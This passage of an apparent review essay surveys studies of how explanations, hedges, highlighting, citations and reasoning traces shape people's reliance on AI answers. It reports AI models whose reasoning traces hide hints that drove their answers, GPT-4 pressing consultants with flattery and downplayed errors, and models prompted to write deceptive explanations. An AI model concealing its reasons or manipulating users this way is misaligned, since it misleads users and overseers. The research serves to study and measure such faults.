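| Rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

The full trace and the two-sided explanation produced the same accuracy and almost the same *d′*. They differed mainly in people's threshold for accepting an answer. People who saw traces accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than people who saw two-sided explanations. The paper states that only the two-sided explanation made people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, but summaries did both too. With full traces, people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with the answer alone.

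Palod and colleagues measured "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and between 40.9% and 43.9% for those who also saw an explanation, so every kind of explanation reduced it. They attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each acceptance rate in the table is based on about a hundred judgements from 25 people, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points, and the main analysis includes no significance tests. All the texts may have helped a little. If a larger study confirms that people accept fewer wrong answers with the two-sided explanation, that explanation would be the better choice when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

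Participants' ratings did not reliably show how well the texts worked. Participants found 83.0% of the rationales and 56.5% of the traces helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written the rationales afterwards. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they did not. The published figures imply that the AI was right in about 55% of cases when they found the trace helpful and 44% when they did not. Participants thus relied on a trace's helpfulness much more than its weak link to correctness justified.

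Researchers can also test whether people examine the reasoning by planting errors in it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a description of a situation, and a model's step-by-step argument about whether the behaviour described was morally acceptable. Some arguments were sound. In the others, they had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail.

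| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details but missed about 60% of the omissions. Omissions were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in the ordinary output of six models. A confident tone, with words like "definitely" and "obvious", cut the odds that people reported an error by about 40%, but it did not change how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

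Participants who agreed with the verdict and trusted the system were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people who like a conclusion stop scrutinising the argument. But people who find an error should trust the system less, so at least part of the correlation reflects good judgement. Detection rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Finding an error in the reasoning also differs from catching a wrong answer, since a flawed argument can reach an acceptable verdict.

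Felder and colleagues built ReTrace to make traces easier to follow. It uses a language model to divide a trace into phases and summarise each one, then displays them as an interactive diagram. Eighteen people understood the model's strategy better with the diagrams than with the raw text, and found the task less demanding. The study did not measure whether they could tell when the model's answer was wrong. Understanding a model better does not necessarily help people do this, as in the study with the plates of food.

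### Arguments for and against

All the displays described so far, apart from Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanation, support a single answer. Miller argued in 2023 that this is the wrong way to support a decision, because people start with a conclusion and then have to check it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) summarises Miller's alternative. For example, a diagnostic system would list diseases A and C as the most likely instead of saying that the patient has A. The doctor would then choose which to examine and see the evidence for and against each.

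The first tests had conflicting results. Kornowicz reports that Le and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify house prices as low, medium or high from six facts. Showing people evidence about each category, without a recommendation, improved their decisions and did not slow them down.

Kornowicz's own experiment found no such gain. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on twenty facts such as age, education and health. A simple statistical model made the recommendations, and GPT-4o turned its SHAP values into written evidence for and against. The table gives the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

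| Display | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, no recommendation | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation with evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request, no recommendation (Miller's proposal) | 0.230 | 52 |

Miller's proposal came last, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.154). Each person made only four estimates, so the scores were noisy. The statistical model, which scored 0.178, was not much better than people working alone, so there was little to gain from any display. Only 63% of those who could request the evidence opened both sides every time.

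The tasks also differed in how much evidence participants had to weigh, with six facts in Le and colleagues' experiment and twenty in Kornowicz's. People who see the evidence without a recommendation have to combine it themselves, although the program has already done so. Miller meant his proposal for rare, important decisions by people who know the field, and neither experiment came close to those conditions.

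Two-sided texts by language models may be easier to use because each side is already a complete argument. Si and colleagues (2024) tested this on fact-checking, using a model to explain both why a claim was true and why it was false. People relied less on wrong explanations than they did with one-sided explanations. But they did not check claims significantly better than people who had search results, and adding one-sided explanations to search results did not help more than search results alone. With 16 people per condition, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

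In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw two-sided explanations accepted 57.3% of the answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation. They did not become more suspicious overall, and they seem to have been somewhat better at choosing which answers to accept. Similarly, Srinivasan and Thomason reduced inappropriate reliance by giving reasons against the AI's answer when users trusted it highly. A two-sided explanation can still mislead if the model argues equally well for both sides regardless of which is right, because it then doesn't help the reader decide between them. It may also distract people who don't need it. Among the participants who said they knew the answer to an exam problem straight away, 80.0% judged the AI correctly with the answer alone and 61.5% with arguments on both sides, though this group was small.

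### Follow-up questions

A user who doubts an explanation can now ask about it, as doctors could with MYCIN, and get an answer in ordinary language. This could let people get exactly the information they lack, but there is little evidence so far that it improves decisions. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which guidance from a chatbot did not improve results and users cared mostly about finishing quickly. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* reports an experiment in which explanations increased overreliance.

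A model's reply to a user's challenge matters even more than its first explanation, because the challenge is the user's attempt to check the answer. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh) describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive techniques in the replies.

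When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If they pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but kept the same conclusion. As the questioning continued, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendly language. In some replies, it admitted errors but described them as minor.

These observations are about the model's replies, not the consultants' final decisions, and defending an answer is not a fault when the answer is right. Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation. The study also used only one business case and one model, which several newer generations have since replaced.

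Users learn little from a model's defence of its answer. If a model defends nine out of ten right answers and nine out of ten wrong ones, its defence is no evidence that an answer is right. Kim and colleagues cite many studies in which language models changed their answers when users challenged them, and users learn no more from a model that gives way whether or not it was right. The consulting study recommends checking facts outside the chat.

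## Experiments with hedged wording, citations and highlighted text

Users can find the weak points of an answer without arguing with the chatbot if the answer already shows them. The model can hedge its claims, the interface can colour doubtful words, and links can lead to evidence. Language models can easily write hedges, and *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people found them more intuitive than numbers.

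A hedge is harder to get right than a confidence score. Errors occur both when the model chooses a word to match the chance that its answer is right and when the reader estimates that chance from the word.

### What "likely" means to the model and to the reader

Psychologists have long asked people what probability they attach to phrases like "toss-up". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined these studies into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings each. The average rating is 0% for "impossible", 50% for "toss-up" and 99% for "definite". Because individual readers differ from these averages, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, treat each hedge as a spread of probabilities, which is wider for phrases that readers disagree about more.

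Duan and colleagues then had language models answer test questions using such phrases, and looked up each phrase in the human table. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the resulting numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school maths problems, they did worse than chance, so the more confidently worded answers tended to be wrong. The models also used some words differently from people. They often wrote "possible" about answers that were more certain than a human reader would take the word to mean, so readers would doubt those answers too much. The numbers became more useful when Duan and colleagues fitted a separate table to each model, but readers would not know these tables.

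More often, models sound too sure. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, asked models the same question many times, counted how often the answers contradicted each other, and compared this with how decisive each answer sounded. On their scale, 1 means the wording matches the model's consistency exactly and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Three fairly small open models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and between 0.55 and 0.59 when the prompt asked for expressions of uncertainty.

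One question was who directed *Two of Us*. The largest of the three models answered Bruce Beresford without any hedge. When asked to express uncertainty, it answered John Henderson "according to IMDb" and added that it could not confirm this. Eikema and colleagues then trained the models on their own answers, rewritten with hedges that matched how consistent the answers were. When the hedges were part of the sentences, scores rose to between 0.71 and 0.79, and the largest model lost at most 3.6 percentage points of accuracy. It now answered that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director, which is oddly worded but does warn the reader not to rely on the name.

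Such training matches the wording to the model's consistency rather than its accuracy. A model trained this way would firmly state any mistake it makes consistently, as DeepSeek Flash did with some trivia questions.

How sure a model sounds also depends on the form of its reply. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, puzzles like this one: a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one. Is it in the blue one? The right answer is that it might be. The model claimed certainty in 14% of such puzzles when it replied in words, in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Larger models' stated confidence did separate right from wrong trivia answers well, so this result doesn't show that words are better than numbers in general.

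Yeh and colleagues adjust an answer's wording after a model has written it. Their program estimates how confident the answer sounds, corrects the estimate using the model's record, looks up hedges that convey the corrected figure, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. This improved calibration by up to 58%. However, language models judged how confident the text sounded, and Duan and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that people would read it the same way.

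### Hedges that carry information and hedges that don't

Readers react strongly to small differences in wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers introduced by different phrases.

| Introduction to the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
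| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Someone who is 95% sure could truthfully say "I'm not 100% sure", yet almost nobody relied on an answer that followed this phrase. It was also among the expressions of doubt that chat models produced most often in the same study. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "I would answer" may be due to chance. The gap between any admission of doubt and any claim of confidence is far too large to be explained that way.

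These figures measure how much a phrase changes people's threshold for accepting an answer. Whether it also helps them tell right answers from wrong ones depends largely on whether it appears beside the wrong ones. Two experiments differ on this point.

Kim and colleagues asked 404 participants to answer eight yes/no medical questions each. Most participants saw responses from a fictional search engine that was right on half of the questions, and all of them could consult any other source they liked. For some participants, half of the responses opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". Others saw an impersonal version, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...". The researchers chose at random which responses to hedge, so the hedges had no connection with errors.

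First-person hedges made people less confident in the system's answers and less likely to agree with them. People who saw these hedges also gave more correct answers than people who saw none. In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these were weaker and not statistically significant. Marketing research had given some reason to expect the opposite, because first-person hedges persuade customers more than impersonal ones do.

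The simplest explanation for the gain in accuracy is that people accepted fewer answers, since the hedges contained no information about errors. When the AI is right only half the time, accepting fewer answers, both right and wrong, raises people's score even if *d′* hardly changes, as in the first example of 100 cases. The gain is therefore not evidence that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The hedges may also have led some people to check other sources, which would be a real improvement.

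In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested hedges that did contain information. The 301 participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right, without seeing the model's own probability. Most knew too little about the subjects to judge the answers themselves, so they had to rely on the text. The questions came from school and professional exams for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and from a trivia collection for GPT-4o.

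The researchers looked for two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between "what LLMs know and what people think they know", as their university, UC Irvine (2025), put it. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the model's probabilities and people's estimates separate right answers from wrong ones.

People who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. People may have overestimated accuracy partly because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the range of the models' confidence evenly. As a result, the models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, which is probably less often than participants expected.

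In the second experiment, the explanations came in three lengths and began with wording of low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's own probability, both gaps narrowed, as people's estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. These hedges put the model's confidence score into words, so they cannot be more informative than the score. The experiment measured people's belief about each answer, which may not fully match which answers they accept.

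Designers already use first-person hedges. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* cites the experiment by Kim and colleagues and recommends phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users. If the system is usually right, these measures may lead people to reject good answers.

### Highlighting doubtful words

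A hedge usually covers a whole sentence, while highlighting can pick out a single name or number. A language model produces text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Most highlighters colour the tokens to which the model gave a low probability.

Those probabilities reflect the choice of wording as much as the facts. If a sentence could begin equally well with "Canberra", "The capital" or "Australia's", none of these openings gets a high probability, even though the fact is not in doubt. A model that has learned a common mistake may give the wrong word a high probability, and once it has written a wrong first name, it will almost certainly add the matching surname. Readers who treat coloured words as likely errors will therefore check some correct words and miss some errors.

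Vasconcelos and colleagues, who also ran the maze experiments, compared two kinds of highlight in code completion, where a model suggests the next lines of a program. One marked the tokens with the lowest probability, and the other marked the tokens that a programmer was most likely to change. The 30 programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits with the second kind, and preferred it. Highlights based on token probability were no better than none. The edit-based highlights come close to showing programmers where they will have to intervene, but predicting edits requires some record of what programmers have changed before.

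Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested highlighting on reasoning and estimation, alongside a plain disclaimer. They recruited 400 people, who each answered two hard law-school-test questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. People answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for good and bad advice to be equally common. There were four versions of the advice:

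- The ordinary version gave an answer and an explanation.
- The disclaimer version added the same sentence every time, reminding people to verify the information.
- The highlighted version coloured tokens red if their probability was below about 37% and pink if it was below about 61%.
- The implicit version argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out.

The table shows the law-school questions on which people's first answer differed from the advice. The *d′* values come from the group averages.

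| Advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With highlights | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlights mostly made people less willing to take advice. People accepted significantly fewer wrong answers, but seemingly also fewer right ones, and their ability to tell the two apart (*d′*) barely changed. The disclaimer was the only addition that significantly raised the ratio of right to wrong advice taken (p = 0.04). This is surprising, because a sentence that appears under every answer can't show which answers are wrong. It may have prompted people to think again without much extra effort.

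However, the evidence for the disclaimer is thin. It comes from only two law-school questions, each rate is based on fewer than a hundred decisions, and the researchers made many comparisons. In the jar task, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the same ratio, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions on either task. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

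People who saw highlights also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw the ordinary version did. On the law-school questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. They saw a reminder on every page that red meant uncertain, but nobody told them that the colours came from token probabilities. However, Bo and colleagues cite an earlier study of information search in which highlighting reduced overreliance.

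### Doubt in long answers

For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked twelve daily users of language models to mark whatever seemed doubtful in biographies, accounts of events and scientific explanations, all written by a small model, Qwen3-8B. Some people marked a single date, others a whole passage on a subject they didn't know, and others the relation between two statements. One participant asked how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. Highlighting either date would not convey that question. The dates may be consistent, since astronomers recorded a supernova in 1054 and discovered the pulsar it left behind in 1968.

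People judged plausibility partly from the style of the text. Both very specific and vague details made them suspicious. They noticed conflicts with what they already knew, but when they knew nothing about the subject, they felt a general unease without a specific claim to check.

In response, Mei and colleagues built U-Lens, which groups doubtful material into items to inspect, ranks them, and shows why each may be unreliable and what the user could do about it. Eighteen people checked long answers with both U-Lens and a version that had only confidence cues, with a limit on how much they could verify. With U-Lens, they checked more efficiently, chose better targets and found the work less demanding. The study compared two ways of showing doubt, so we can't tell from it whether either is better than an unmarked answer.

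### Citations and links to evidence

A citation makes a claim easier to check. In the 2025 experiment with the invented model Theta, clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Hedged wording and highlighted text have rarely had both effects.

A link can expose an error only if someone opens it and the source contradicts the claim. Otherwise, the reference may just make the claim seem more credible, as an empty explanation can. References can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues recall that in 2023 a lawyer filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Readers can't tell such references from real ones without searching for them.

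When a chatbot analyses data, there may be no outside source to cite. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) instead link each figure to the steps that produced it, in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. Suppose a chatbot reports that 31.3% of an online shop's mobile visitors from South Africa abandon their carts. This could mean 31.3% of all these visitors or of only those who put something in a cart. When the user hovers over the figure, a panel shows that the program selected mobile sessions from South Africa, found that 67.3% added an item and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second percentage from the first, so the figure is a share of all these visitors. Existing chatbots often show program code instead, which many users can't read.

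Law and colleagues tested the links in two experiments with 90 people each, all of whom did some data analysis at work. Participants rated the accuracy of ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). In the first experiment, average ratings were 0.93 with no explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with the linked steps. Every claim in that experiment was right, so the results show only that both kinds of support made people more willing to believe the claims.

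In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong. In one, the program had correctly computed that the United States had 1,844 times as many sessions as Colombia, but the ratio was written as "over 2,000 times". In another, the program had left out an age filter, so a figure for all visitors was presented as one for those aged 45 to 70.

| Shown with each claim | Rating of right claims | Rating of wrong claims |
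|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Program code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Linked steps, errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the claims rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the right ones. People who saw the linked steps rated the right ones much higher. But the interface showed wrong claims in red, marked the conflicting figure in the panel, and had the panel open from the start, so participants did not have to decide which claims to check or find the errors themselves. As with the maze route that turned blue after crossing a wall, the result mainly shows that people believe a correct warning. The code is better evidence that access to the working helps, because nothing in it marked the errors, and people who saw it still rated the wrong claims much lower than people who saw no explanation did.

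The experiment also assumed that the checker makes no mistakes. In the proposed system, a second AI agent verifies the claims and marks those it judges correct in blue. If it missed an error, the user would see a wrong claim marked in blue beside a tidy list of steps, and the ratings of 2.79 for right claims suggest that few people would question it.

Participants who saw errors marked in red rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 0.77 on average, compared with 1.80 for those who saw the code, although the same number of claims was wrong in both groups. As with the plates of food, people gave higher ratings when the display exposed fewer mistakes.

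## Experiments with wrong or misleading explanations

The red marks in the chatbot experiment were always correct, but explanations in ordinary use can be wrong or misleading. Suppose an AI correctly identifies a building as Art Deco. Its explanation may be mistaken about the building, for example by pointing to flowing floral ornament, which is typical of Art Nouveau. It may be unfaithful, if it points to the geometric ornament when the AI used the photograph's file name. Or it may be deliberately deceptive, if someone instructed the AI to argue for a particular answer whether or not it is right.

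An explanation can be mistaken, unfaithful or deceptive, and it can have one of these faults without the others. For example, geometric ornament is a good reason to call a building Art Deco, but an AI that gives this reason without having used it is giving an unfaithful explanation. Users see only an answer and some text or colours, so they can't observe any of these faults directly. Noticing a mistake takes knowledge of architecture, which people who ask for help may lack. Detecting unfaithfulness takes experiments on the model, and detecting deception may take access to its instructions.

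### Wrong explanations for right answers

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) had 136 people identify birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation, which was sometimes wrong. The wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy, particularly that of non-experts, according to the summary by Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* An experienced birdwatcher can dismiss a wrong description of a bird and still accept the AI's identification, but a beginner has little other knowledge to judge it by.

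Wrong explanations might also harm people after they stop using the AI, if they learn from them. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Be Fooled* with 160 people, who classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then twelve with or without help, then six more alone. The advice came from GPT-4o and was always right, but in one group the accompanying explanations described features of the wrong style, chosen so that the errors would not be obvious from a glance at the photograph. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and ChatGPT marked the descriptions.

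| Group (40 people each) | Correct before | Correct during the main task | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54% | 61% | 51% | 57% |
| Answer only | 52% | 88% | 65% | 62% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 59% | 93% | 73% | 60% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 52% | 86% | 63% | 55% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations impair people's ability to do the task alone and to reason about it. The evidence that they impair people's ability to do the task alone is weak. People who had seen wrong explanations improved by 11 percentage points from the start, and afterwards they did not do significantly worse than people who had seen only answers, or than people who had seen correct explanations (p = 0.085). The group with correct explanations finished highest partly because it started highest, and it improved no more than the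 group that saw only answers.

The evidence on reasoning is a little stronger. People who had seen wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only answers (p = 0.046), but not significantly worse than the other two groups. The session took about 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether false ideas about the styles last for days or weeks. It may also understate the harm, because participants could open an accurate description of the styles at any time during the main task.

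While the AI was helping, people rejected 14% of its right answers when the explanations were wrong and 7.5% when they were correct, a significant difference. Wrong explanations can therefore make people rely too little on an AI. Because the AI's answers were all right, the experiment can't show whether wrong explanations also make people accept wrong answers.

### Testing whether highlights are faithful

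The most common tests of a feature attribution remove parts of the input in order of their supposed importance. If the coloured words in a hotel review drove the program's verdict, deleting them should change its score more than deleting other words. For example, if the score falls from 82% to 40% without the three most strongly coloured words, but only to 78% without three uncoloured ones, the colours at least partly reflect which words influenced the program.

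Baer and colleagues note that the results of such tests depend on how the tester removes or alters the words, and that different versions of the test can disagree. Researchers can instead create artificial data with a known deciding feature and check whether the highlights fall on it, but a program can be accurate on such data without using that feature. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that explanations can also vary when the data and the model stay the same, so two people might get different reasons for the same decision.

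Baer and colleagues then tested whether more faithful highlights help people understand a system. They showed 200 participants wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the highlights to find the right stretch. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlights partly off that stretch. Participants practised on twenty curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for twenty more.

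| Highlighted area on the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. The experiment did not establish whether 85% is worse than 100%, but people learned almost nothing at 70% or below. Improving an explanation from 55% to 70% would raise its score without visibly benefiting users. Even in the lowest group, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the highest. With perfect highlights, more than half of the participants still got fewer than 16 of the 20 predictions right. The experiment did not test whether people could catch the AI's errors.

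### Planting a hint

To test whether a reasoning trace is faithful, researchers usually ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint that points to a wrong option the second time. If the model switches to that option, the hint has probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention this. In a 2025 evaluation by Yanda Chen and colleagues, the traces did so in 25% of such switches for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

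Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on twelve open-weight models, with 498 questions and several kinds of hint. The hints changed the models' answers 10,276 times. Young judged the traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed whether the trace presented the answer as depending on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and three other models judged the traces where it found none.

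| Hint | Share acknowledged, Claude's judgement | Share acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data include an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

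Nearly every trace influenced by the professor apparently mentioned the professor, but only about half gave the professor's view as a reason for the answer. A user who reads an expert's view, followed by a page of seemingly independent argument, may not realise that the view determined the answer.

By Claude's judgement, the share ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. A model's figure can also vary between studies. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and suggests this is because his hints were more explicit, his criteria were broader and the model may have been updated. The ranking of hints is also uncertain because the two methods of judging produced different rankings.

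Final answers may leave out more than traces do. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select one answer, so they had no reason to list what influenced it. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

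In ordinary use, the hint may be the user's own opinion. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models contested questions, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. Among the answers that matched those views, they counted how often the trace recorded a decision to adapt the answer to the user. In every model, this happened less often when the evidence came from a tool, such as one that retrieves emails, than when it was in the user's message. It also happened less often when the model had to infer the views from raw emails or notes than when it received a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tools and messages by at most seven percentage points.

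Some of these answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence, in which case the trace left nothing out. The hint test has a similar problem, because a trace may mention a hint that had no influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can also be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the model might narrow the options to two using the reasoning in the trace, then choose between them using the hint. The trace would then be incomplete, but the reasoning in it would be reasoning the model had used.

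In another test, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the model's answer changed. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach its answer. According to Young, they found that how often the answer changed varied considerably between tasks, so a trace that is a good guide to a model's answers on one subject may be a poor guide on another.

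### Explanations built to deceive

A designer can make an explanation unfaithful on purpose. Suppose a lender's program uses applicants' sex, although the rules forbid it, and the lender explains its decisions with LIME. The designer can choose which facts LIME's simpler model may use. If these include occupation and working hours but not sex, the simpler model may still match most of the program's answers, because men and women differ on average in both. The loan officer then sees bars for occupation and hours but none for sex. An auditor with access to the program could expose this by changing only the applicant's sex and checking whether the answer changes.

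Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, which found that incorrect explanations can affect people's trust in AI used in law and criminal justice. Baer and colleagues cite three studies in which explanations raised trust even when they were incorrect, but also two in which nonsensical or largely incorrect explanations could lower it. The first three are probably the better guide to explanations made to deceive, since those would normally look plausible.

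Researchers can get a language model to write misleading explanations just by telling it to. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues picked the second-best answer to each of 500 common-sense questions and told three models to convince readers that it was definitely correct. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of. The right answer was "control", but ChatGPT had to argue for "trouble". Crowdworkers rated how convincing the wrong answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation.

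| Model that wrote the explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| ChatGPT | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but only GPT-4's is large enough to matter much. Even that one is uncertain, because the "before" ratings should not depend on the model but differ between models by up to 0.78 points. No explanation changed the ratings by that much. The answers were also only slightly worse than the right ones, and people rated them instead of choosing between them. The models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how persuasive current models would be.

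How the explanations persuaded people may be more informative. Crowdworkers rated the factual correctness of GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5. GPT-4 Turbo classified more than 60% of the explanations for common-sense questions as selecting facts or evidence to suit the answer. If most of the sentences are true, a reader who checks them one by one will find little wrong. To notice the selection, the reader would have to ask what the explanation leaves out, and people missed most omissions when Park and colleagues removed steps from moral arguments. Honest rationales can also persuade people to follow bad advice, as in the health competition, so a deceptive designer needs no special technique.

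### Whether a faithful explanation is enough

A faithful explanation can describe a bad reason. Suppose people who applied for loans at night happened to default more often in a lender's past data, so its program marks down night applicants. A faithful chart shows a long bar for the time of application. One loan officer may see a flaw in the program, while another may decide that people who apply at night are probably desperate and accept the refusal. Baer and colleagues describe such an explanation as right about the model and wrong about the task, and leave open whether users would notice. The apartment-pricing study gives some reason to doubt that they would, because seeing the model's actual weights did not help people correct its large errors.

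An officer who notices a bad reason can't reject the answer on that basis alone, because the answer may still be right. As with the amber mark, deciding such cases without the program helps only if the officer does better on them than the program does.

An unfaithful chart would leave out the time of application and take away even that chance. A faithful chart is probably more useful to the program's developer, who can see the same odd bar in dozens of files and remove the time of application from the data.

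## Studies of clinicians

Doctors and nurses should be better able than most people to judge an AI's reasons. A doctor knows that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, for example, while a loan officer may not know whether the time of an application matters. Studies of clinicians can therefore show whether professional knowledge helps people use explanations to catch mistakes.

The cases in these studies are realistic but seldom involve actual patients. Most participants read vignettes (short written descriptions of patients) or look at stored scans. For example, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* presented the data of 24 patients in a layout similar to British intensive-care records. It asked doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour, but a wrong dose could not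 harm anyone.

### Heatmaps and biased advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by an AI that bases its answers on bad reasons. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause.

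Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the AI was deliberately biased. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia from signs of age in the X-ray. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

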